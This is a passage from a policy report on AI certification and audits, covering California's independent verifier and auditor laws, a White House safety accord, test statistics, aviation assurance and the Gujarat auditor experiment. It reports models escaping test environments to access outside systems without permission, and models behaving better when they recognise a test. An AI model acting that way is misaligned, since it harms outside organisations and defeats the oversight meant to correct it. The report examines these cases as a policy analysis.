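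By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish how to apply to become an IVO, the criteria for approval, and the procedures for suspending or removing one. There is no deadline for approving the first IVO. When it writes the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can:

- assess the risks of an AI system in operation, and explain the measurements it used
- employ or hire people with enough technical expertise
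- manage conflicts of interest
- reach its conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses

The company under assessment can pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out bonuses for favourable reports, though the IVO still has an incentive to please a client that might hire it again.

The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must align its criteria with existing standards where feasible, and let companies reuse earlier audits that meet the law's requirements. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might therefore avoid repeating some of the work.

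Two omissions will limit what an IVO can achieve. The law gives it no right to see a developer's internal tests, staff or unreleased models, so access depends on what the developer agrees to in the contract. The 737 MAX crashes show how an assessor with limited access could miss the most important fact about a product. The law also doesn't require an IVO to publish results. Each year an IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and report any changes to its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to report whom it assessed or how many did badly.

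If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law treats an audit of that system "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" as relevant but not decisive. For example, if a patient sues the developer of a triage program, the developer can tell the court about the audit, and the patient can reply that it was shallow or that the developer ignored its findings. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, which would mean that this clause changes very little.

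### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

Newsom signed a stricter companion bill, AB 1405 (Chapter 178), on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering.

The definition of a covered audit includes only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably fall outside this definition, unless the company also used it to check compliance with a California law. As of August 2026, legislative staff noted that California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. Lawmakers had removed audit requirements from bills on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models),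 companion chatbots and bias in healthcare. The register may therefore cover few audits at first, though it will be useful if the state requires them later.

Registered auditors cannot assess work that they designed or carried out for the client. Anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months cannot join the audit team, and nobody on the team may seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft of the rules would also have barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. Dropping this ban was probably a mistake, because an auditor who hopes to be hired the following month has a reason to be lenient even if they don't apply until the work is over.

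The auditor must give the client a report with the results, the evidence behind them, and suggested remedies for each deficiency. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including any important information or systems the auditor could not access. This disclosure is one of the best provisions in either law, because it makes a restricted audit harder to pass off as a thorough one. But the client can keep the report private.

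Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The text itself sets no fines.

Licensed accountants get a form of deemed status. If they follow their profession's existing standards, the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This suits audits of a company's controls, in which accountants have long experience. It would work much less well for technical assessments of AI models, since few accountants could judge whether a developer's tests for dangerous behaviour were any good.

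### Why supporters and opponents disagreed

By the end of August, Anthropic, Fathom and the advocacy group Encode were the listed supporters of SB 813, and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, was the only listed opponent. Consumer lawyers and several business groups had objected to earlier versions.

Anthropic argued that an ordinary audit checks whether a company has the controls the law requires, while an IVO has the expertise to examine the model itself and judge what it could do. Anthropic, which also wants testing to become mandatory, described this as a way to "check the homework" of AI developers. Fathom argued that IVOs could update their methods faster than a legislature, and that developers would compete to earn an IVO's approval. This "race to the top" is possible, but developers could just as easily look for the most lenient IVO, particularly with no common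 standard to limit leniency.

The BSA thought that a separate Californian system was premature, that the bill did too little to ensure IVOs were competent, and that the state should build on national and international accreditation. It also worried that courts would come to expect voluntary audits. For example, a lawyer might ask a jury why a developer had never had one. SB 813 partly addresses this, because failing to comply with a standard cannot by itself make a company liable, but that failure could still count alongside other evidence. The BSA was also right that the law never defines "identified standards", and courts will have to work out which audits qualify.

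The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, writing that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common procedures or rules of conduct. The Assembly committee reasonably took this as a case for creating such rules. Lawmakers who wait for the profession to mature before regulating auditors, and for regulated auditors before requiring audits, may never do either.

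The demand for international standards is more persuasive, especially for small companies that sell in many places. But the current accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 covers certifiers of management systems. It does not show that an assessor can find a hidden fault in a model, which is the ability California hopes to identify.

Some reactions to the final laws were cautiously favourable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system in which more audits are "required or expected". OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction, though it would have preferred a federal requirement for independent technical assessment.

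### South Korea and proposals elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies a clearer reason to seek certification. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems used in medical care, recruitment, lending and energy supply. Article 30 allows the government to support verification and certification that organisations carry out voluntarily. A company that provides high-impact AI must try to have it verified or certified beforehand, and public bodies that want to use such AI must give priority consideration to verified or certified products.

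A duty to make an effort is hard to enforce, so the preference in public purchasing may matter more. A hospital software company that wants government customers would benefit from a certificate, but under SB 813 it would not. How much it benefits depends on which certificates public bodies accept and whether they will turn down a cheaper product without one.

Several American proposals would go further and make assessment compulsory for the largest developers. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would get access to all the materials it reasonably needs, state officials could read its report, and the developer would have to publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor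 JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. California was considering annual audits for companion chatbots, Ohio had an IVO bill, and Connecticut had a bill for an IVO pilot programme. In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVOs would see unredacted documents and could interview staff, and the Center could refer problems to the attorney general. The federal IVOs would therefore have much more power than California's.

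### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The federal government also tests some frontier models itself. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so that officials could assess capabilities and security before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the work. An executive order in June provided for voluntary testing before release, and officials then drafted a framework for it.

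On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies went to the White House to review the draft. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would see the details, and that participation would be voluntary. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the meeting was supposed to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models, but smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy.

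The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. An AI developer could train a model on known questions, much as eClinicalWorks allegedly built its software around a known certification test, and some tests for biological or cyber weapons would be dangerous to publish. But without revealing the questions, the government could publish the types of risk it tests for and what it does when a model performs badly. For now, a hospital or bank can't learn anything from the fact that a model went through federal testing, because it doesn't know what the model had to do.

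### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures. Trump had begun using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to do the same.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

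1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether a model breaks into computer systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team confirms that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
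4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company acts on them.

The first layer is a response to real incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models left a test environment, reached the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar problems. In such cases, the company's monitoring should detect the model's unusual activity. The internal team might test the monitoring by staging an escape. The outside auditor would check that the test was realistic, and the board committee would ask why the model had internet access.

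The board committee could be the most useful layer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives would have found the warnings harder to ignore if independent directors had also received them. INPO uses similar pressure when a utility ignores its findings.

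The third layer is the weakest part of the accord. Mascellino reports no definition of an independent auditor, no deadline for the first audit, no duty to publish the results and no penalty for a company that never hires an auditor. A signatory could choose a small firm that gets most of its income from that signatory, show it only a few documents, and keep the report private. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company also sets its own limits, so its controls can work perfectly while the model is still dangerous.

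Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Trump also compared it to a constitution and presented it as evidence that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. This approach has some merits. The accord calls for outside audits now, over a year before California has to publish its criteria for IVOs, and it covers several of the companies with the most powerful models. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and people who build these models know things about them that legislators don't.

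A moral obligation arguably has little force if nobody can tell whether a company has met it. Responsible Care also relied on chief executives' word in the 1990s, and its results on pollution were disappointing. INPO probably did better, but it had its own inspectors and the backing of a regulator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord says that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

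The accord also leaves out most high-risk AI. It applies to frontier models, and the dangers it lists are mainly hacking and weapons. A company that makes software to rank job applicants or detect cancer has made no promise under it, even if its product runs on a signatory's model.

The accord is a pledge to undergo assessment, with no common standard to pass and no certifier that could withdraw approval. For now, therefore, customers can't ask OpenAI or Google for proof that they have met the accord, as they could ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the six companies hire auditors who use different methods, their results won't be comparable. California's criteria could help with part of this, since a signatory that wanted its audit taken seriously could choose an IVO once the state has approved some.

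## What testing can prove about an AI system

California's law on AI assessors and the White House accord both rely on outsiders to examine AI systems, but neither specifies how many tests are enough. That depends mainly on how rare failures have to be. A few thousand tests can provide useful evidence that a hospital triage program makes no more than one serious mistake in 1,000 uses, but no realistic number could show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours.

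### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a triage program fails with probability p each time a nurse uses it, and an assessor runs n independent tests. The program passes any one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the assessor needs enough tests that a program with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

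(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. The assessor therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free tests to claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses, and about 3 million to claim fewer than one in a million.

If the program fails once during testing, the assessor must add the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side of the inequality, and the number of tests needed rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. After one failure in 3,000 tests, the assessor can claim only that the program fails less than about once in 630 uses.

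| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The assessor has to fix the number of tests and the number of failures allowed in advance. Otherwise a developer could keep trying until it passed by chance. A program that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, but if the developer submits ten slightly different, equally bad versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A certificate that mentions only the successful attempt would be misleading.

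Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that testing is much easier for a system that receives few inputs in real use but can process each one quickly in a test. A recruitment program may rank a few hundred applicants a day, but a tester could give it millions of applications in a week. It is harder to get millions of realistic cases and to know the right answer to each. Testing the triage program, for example, requires patient records with diagnoses that doctors later confirmed.

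### Why aircraft software needs other evidence

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains how this leads to a target of one in a billion flight hours for each kind of failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures to prevent. For it to be unlikely that any of them happens in 10 million hours, each can happen only about once in a billion hours.

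By the formula above, an assessor would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on 1,000 computers. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Engineers can't avoid this problem by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as engineers removed six bugs. But a flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up quickly. If the trend continued perfectly, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each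 repair also creates a new program, so the earlier tests were not run on the program that will fly.

Aviation relies heavily on evidence about how a company developed its software. The main standard is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2012. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect. Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B, of which all apply at level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. People independent of the development team must meet some of the objectives.

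The developer of a program that pumps fuel between an aircraft's tanks has to write detailed requirements, link each one to the code that implements it, and link both to tests. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests never run some of the code, either the requirements are incomplete or that code has no purpose and could do something unexpected in flight. The developer can also replace some tests with mathematical proofs. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, reports that this has saved companies money on repeated work.

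More evidence that software is correct does not obviously translate into a particular failure rate. Rushby describes one way to link the two, in which experts estimate the probability that the software has no dangerous fault. The chance of failure is then the probability that a fault exists multiplied by the probability that a faulty version fails. For example, if experts estimate a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, and tests suggest that a faulty version would fail at most once in 1,000 uses, the combined estimate is at most one failure in 100,000 uses. However, the 1% is a judgment that no realistic amount of testing could confirm.

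By 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Rushby credits this record partly to experienced companies, slow changes in aircraft design and careful accident investigations. Software can also correctly implement a dangerous requirement. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) attributes the 737 MAX crashes to a failure to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, rather than to code that departed from its specification.

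### Which evidence is hard to produce for a neural network

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies writing aviation's AI standard, identifies the main difficulties: people can't directly understand the resulting design, and engineers can't trace its details to particular requirements. For example, if a camera system is required to recognise a runway in rain, no engineer can point to the weights that meet that requirement.

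Measuring which code the tests exercised is also much less informative for a neural network. A network usually performs the same multiplications on every image, so a test with one picture of a runway could exercise nearly all the code without showing what happens in fog. Proofs are possible for small networks, but Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact methods at a few thousand neurons.

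The argument from perfection, that a system probably has no dangerous faults, also fails. A triage network known to miss 2% of heart attacks certainly has a dangerous fault, so the assessor has to rely on its measured failure rate.

Regulators are trying to replace the missing evidence with evidence about data and training. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) lists records of how the developer trained the network, evidence that the training data represents real operating conditions, and a definition of the conditions in which the network may operate. The developer or operator also has to monitor whether operating conditions drift away from those in the training data. These requirements are sensible, but practical guidance for the period after release remains vague, and developers will find it hard to show that a dataset represents conditions nobody thought to include.

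### Aviation's AI standard

SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 began working together on a standard in 2019. In 2020 Mark Roboff, then the SAE committee's chairman, wrote in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that he expected a usable method by autumn 2022. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. In early December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December.

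The draft presented in 2025 covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before release and do not change in use. It leaves out information security and human factors. It also stops at level C, which corresponds to roughly one failure in 100,000 hours, so a developer could not use it for a network whose failure might directly cause a crash. Stopping there makes sense because that failure rate can be tested. Ruling it out takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 computers could complete in about four months.

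The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing regulations alongside the standard. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 but had not yet responded to the public comments. In June 2026 EASA extended its technical guidance to more advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. EUROCAE doesn't expect its own report on reinforcement learning until June 2027.

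Roboff suggested treating a network more like a pilot. Examiners could check its training data as they would a flight school's curriculum and then give it the equivalent of a flight test. They wouldn't need to inspect its neurons, since they don't inspect a pilot's. The comparison is useful, but Lohn (2020) notes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that pilots differ from one another, which gives some protection against the whole fleet making the same mistake. There is no such variation among 1,000 aircraft that carry the same network, so they all share its faults.

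### When test cases are unlike real use

The 3/p rule assumes that the assessor draws test cases at random from the situations the system will meet. Developers usually set aside part of their original data for testing, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Lohn warns that real use may differ from both. A triage program could do well on records from a large city hospital but badly at a rural clinic with older equipment.

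Even a representative sample can include too few people from a small group to reveal a problem affecting them. If 1% of patients have a rare heart condition, 3,000 tests will include about 30 of them. If there are no failures, the assessor can claim an overall failure rate below one in 1,000, but only a rate below about one in ten for those patients. The same problem arises when certifying a recruitment system if few of the test applicants belong to a particular ethnic group.

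The tests also have to be independent. An assessor might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times to get 3,000 tests. If the system tends to pass or fail all versions of a scenario together, the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 100 would. Even if the system passes them all, they rule out only a failure rate above about 3%. Rewording is still worthwhile because small changes can affect the result. Levy and Perl cite 2025 work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes in wording switched leading language models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

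Correlated failures also limit the benefit of a second model that checks the first. If each model fails once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million uses. But two models trained on similar data may fail on the same cases. If the second model fails on one in ten of the first model's mistakes, both will fail once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby think using different models helps, but say the benefit is very difficult to quantify.

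People change their behaviour as well. Nurses who check every recommendation in the first month may stop after a year without obvious mistakes, and errors they would have caught will reach patients. Job applicants may learn which phrases the recruitment program rewards. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that users adapt to systems and find unintended uses for them, which is a bigger problem when the users are members of the public rather than trained operators.

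### Updates after the certificate

Like a product certificate, a test result covers only one version of a product. The failure rate may change if the developer alters the model, its instructions or the tools it can use. The rate can also change when the company selling the product does nothing, because its supplier may update the underlying model.

An assessor doesn't always have to start again when a system is updated. Suppose version 1 passed 3,000 tests without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The assessor then gives versions 1 and 2 another 3,000 cases, and they produce identical answers. This suggests, also with 95% confidence, that the versions differ in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, so version 2 should fail in fewer than two in 1,000. Confidence in this combined claim is at least 90%, because either of the two claims behind it could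 be wrong. The comparison takes less work than the original tests because nobody needs to know the right answers.

Small changes can accumulate, however. If the developer updates the program every week and compares each version only with the previous one, each comparison could miss an increase of up to one failure per 1,000 uses. After 52 updates, the failure rate could exceed 5%. The developer can avoid this by comparing every new version with the one the assessor originally tested. But a useful update will often change many answers, and someone has to check whether the new ones are better.

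Model drift can also raise the failure rate even if the software doesn't change. A system that keeps learning in use may have no fixed version to test.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers and outside testers have found that advanced language models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. A model may say so in the reasoning it writes before answering, for instance after noting that a scenario seems artificial. In some experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to recognise a test, and misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed that recognition. A model could behave better in tests without planning to deceive anyone, if it has learned that certain kinds of text call for especially careful answers.

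A model that can recognise tests may pass them even if it is dangerous in real use. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in one of every 100 real uses, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves safely in those. In a set of 3,000 tests, it would behave as it does in real use in only about 150. It would have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000, compared with practically zero if it couldn't recognise tests. If it recognised every test, adding more would not reveal the dangerous behaviour.

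Random selection of test cases would have exposed the shortcut that eClinicalWorks allegedly used, but it may not work for AI models, because a model could recognise a new test by its style. Assessors could use records of real cases, make the test environment resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, and compare test results with behaviour after release. Test recognition matters most for language models and agents. A small network that reads X-rays has much less opportunity to detect a test, although it could still respond to a label or format that appears only in the test set.

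### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl propose separating the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the measurement of a system's risk. A public authority would first set a maximum failure rate and define the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then use statistical tools to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would get its certificate only if that bound was below the maximum.

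For a car's automatic braking system, the procedure starts with an image in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian. The testing software makes many slightly altered copies, for example by adding glare or the effect of a scratched lens. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the software can estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The software then averages these estimates over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

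In a comparison on networks of about 300 neurons, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That accuracy is useful for measuring failure rates of several per cent but of little use for a rate of one in a billion. In another comparison, the method estimated a language model's robustness to typing errors at 94.44%, when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

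The margin for sampling error is also a problem. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, under which a margin of t at a confidence level of 1 − α requires about ln(1/α) / (2t²) samples. They say a developer can calculate the number in advance for a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, but they don't give the result, which is about 2.3 billion billion images. At a million images a second, the test would take roughly 73,000 years. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The simple rule for tests with no failures would require 4.6 billion images. Their braking example illustrates the procedure but doesn't report measurements from an actual braking system.

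For more modest limits, the proposal could support a specific statement in a certificate, such as "glare makes this network miss fewer than 1% of the pedestrians it would otherwise detect". Another assessor could repeat the test and disprove the statement if it were false, which is a major advantage over a certificate that only describes a company's procedures. Retesting after an update would not require access to the network's internals.

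But the procedure starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a separate test has to measure how many pedestrians it misses in ordinary conditions. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, fairness and inputs outside the agreed range, and they don't address models that can detect when they are being tested. The formal guarantee no longer applies if the scores don't follow a normal distribution, as often happened when language models were tested on text with typing errors. The authority could narrow the range of inputs until the method works again, but the certificate might then not cover the cases that matter most.

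### The safety-engineering view

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls, argue that testing a model from the outside provides "very low confidence". They would examine the whole system that the model is part of. American aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but assess software only as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft.

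Their summary of safety engineering has eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the people who use the system.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Identify how it could cause harm.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every identified hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
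8. Write an assurance case, a structured argument that the evidence justifies using the system.

Most AI testing belongs to step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis, the check on the requirements, and the assurance case more important than this step and more likely to go wrong. For the triage program, hazard analysis might reveal that a patient who speaks little English can't describe chest pain accurately, a problem that thousands of tests on well-written descriptions would not reveal.

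When engineers can't establish that a component is reliable enough, they can add a "guard", a simpler mechanism that checks its output. For example, a hospital could add a rule that blocks any recommendation by the model to send home a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. Engineers could specify and test this rule by ordinary methods, so certifiers could make a much stronger claim about it than about the model. The guard would still depend on an accurate blood-pressure reading and wouldn't help a heart attack patient whose blood pressure was normal.

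Guards work best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is often true of physical limits, such as the maximum dose of a drug, but no simple rule can determine whether a recruitment program rejected the right applicant.

An assurance case could make a certificate more informative by stating which hazards the developer considered, what evidence supports each claim and where the system may operate. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record objections as well, and to answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. This would help an assessor notice, for example, that a claim about all patients relied on tests at one hospital. But a well-organised argument can still be wrong. Rushby notes that after a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

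The approach is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know whether customers will use it to write advertisements or sort emergency patients. The developer can provide evidence about the model's general behaviour, but a company that uses it to build a triage program has to analyse that program's hazards. A certificate for the model alone therefore can't establish that the triage program is safe.

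## Who pays the certifier and who checks it

Tests alone can rarely show whether an AI system is safe enough, so a certificate depends heavily on the judgment of the examiners who review the evidence. Companies that want an AI certificate usually choose and pay their examiners, as hospitals do, which gives the examiners a reason to be lenient.

Depending on a client for work can influence even an honest assessor. For example, an assessor might be unsure whether 40 patient records from one rural clinic are enough to approve a triage program for every rural clinic. Asking for more would delay the launch and annoy a client who can hire someone else next year, so the assessor may decide that 40 are enough.

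Concern for their reputation also gives certifiers a reason to be strict, because buyers put little value on a certificate from a certifier known to be lenient. But buyers rarely find out how careful a certifier was until something goes wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

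Accreditation keeps out incompetent certifiers and those that sell advice to their own clients, but clients can still choose the accredited certifier they expect to be most lenient. The accreditation body also sees only a sample of the certifier's work, and a file can look complete even if the assessor never asked difficult questions.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

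Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification with the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

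Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of an average audit and left a small profit.
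- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers found that 59% did. For nearly three quarters of the plants, auditors had reported readings just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all the pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

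The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the drop was not due to better auditors joining the new system.

### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For a common measure of organic matter in waste water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

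Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that supported the work, gives the overall reduction as 28%. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

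The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This fits the regulator's pattern of punishment, since it threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest report that an AI assessor sends only to the developer may not have a similar effect.

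The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers did not choose at random which auditors could earn them. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. If the fund had paid more without re-checks, auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent readings.

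The researchers estimated a cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but describe these numbers as tentative. Gujarat's government found the results convincing enough to change its system. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed price.

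### What could carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the auditor measures, so an AI scheme could adopt both. Developers would pay into a fund, and the scheme would choose an assessor at random from those qualified for that kind of system. Very few assessors might be qualified for some systems, and an assessor could need months to understand a large developer's work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

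A flat fee would be harder to copy. About 90% of the plants that filed audits in the experiment were textile factories, so one price suited most of them. A chatbot that answers questions about parking permits takes much less work to assess than a triage program, and an assessor paid the same for both would have a reason to rush the triage program. The scheme would have to set several prices, each high enough to pay for a proper assessment.

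Re-checks require a result that a second team can measure again, which some claims about AI provide. Suppose an assessor reports that a triage program misses 1% of heart attacks. A second team tests the same version on 600 new heart attack cases from similar hospitals and finds 18 misses. If the true rate were 1%, the team should have expected about six, and chance would produce 18 or more less than once in 10,000 attempts. The first assessor would need to explain the discrepancy.

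But much of an AI assessment can't be checked against a measurement, as a pollution report can. Two honest assessors can disagree about whether a developer considered the right dangers or whether a board of directors takes warnings seriously. If a scheme paid them more for agreeing, each would have a reason to write what they expected the other to write. An assessor who found a danger that everyone else had missed could even lose money because the scheme would treat the finding as an error.

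A scheme could instead plant a fault and see whether the assessor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something as a test. For AI, the scheme might alter a recruitment program to mark down applicants with career gaps, then include it in an assessor's ordinary work. This would objectively measure the assessor's skill, but only at finding faults that the scheme's staff could think of and build.

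### How unapproved silicone got past a certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. EU law required manufacturers to get approval from a certifier, called a notified body, before selling such implants, but it let them choose which one.

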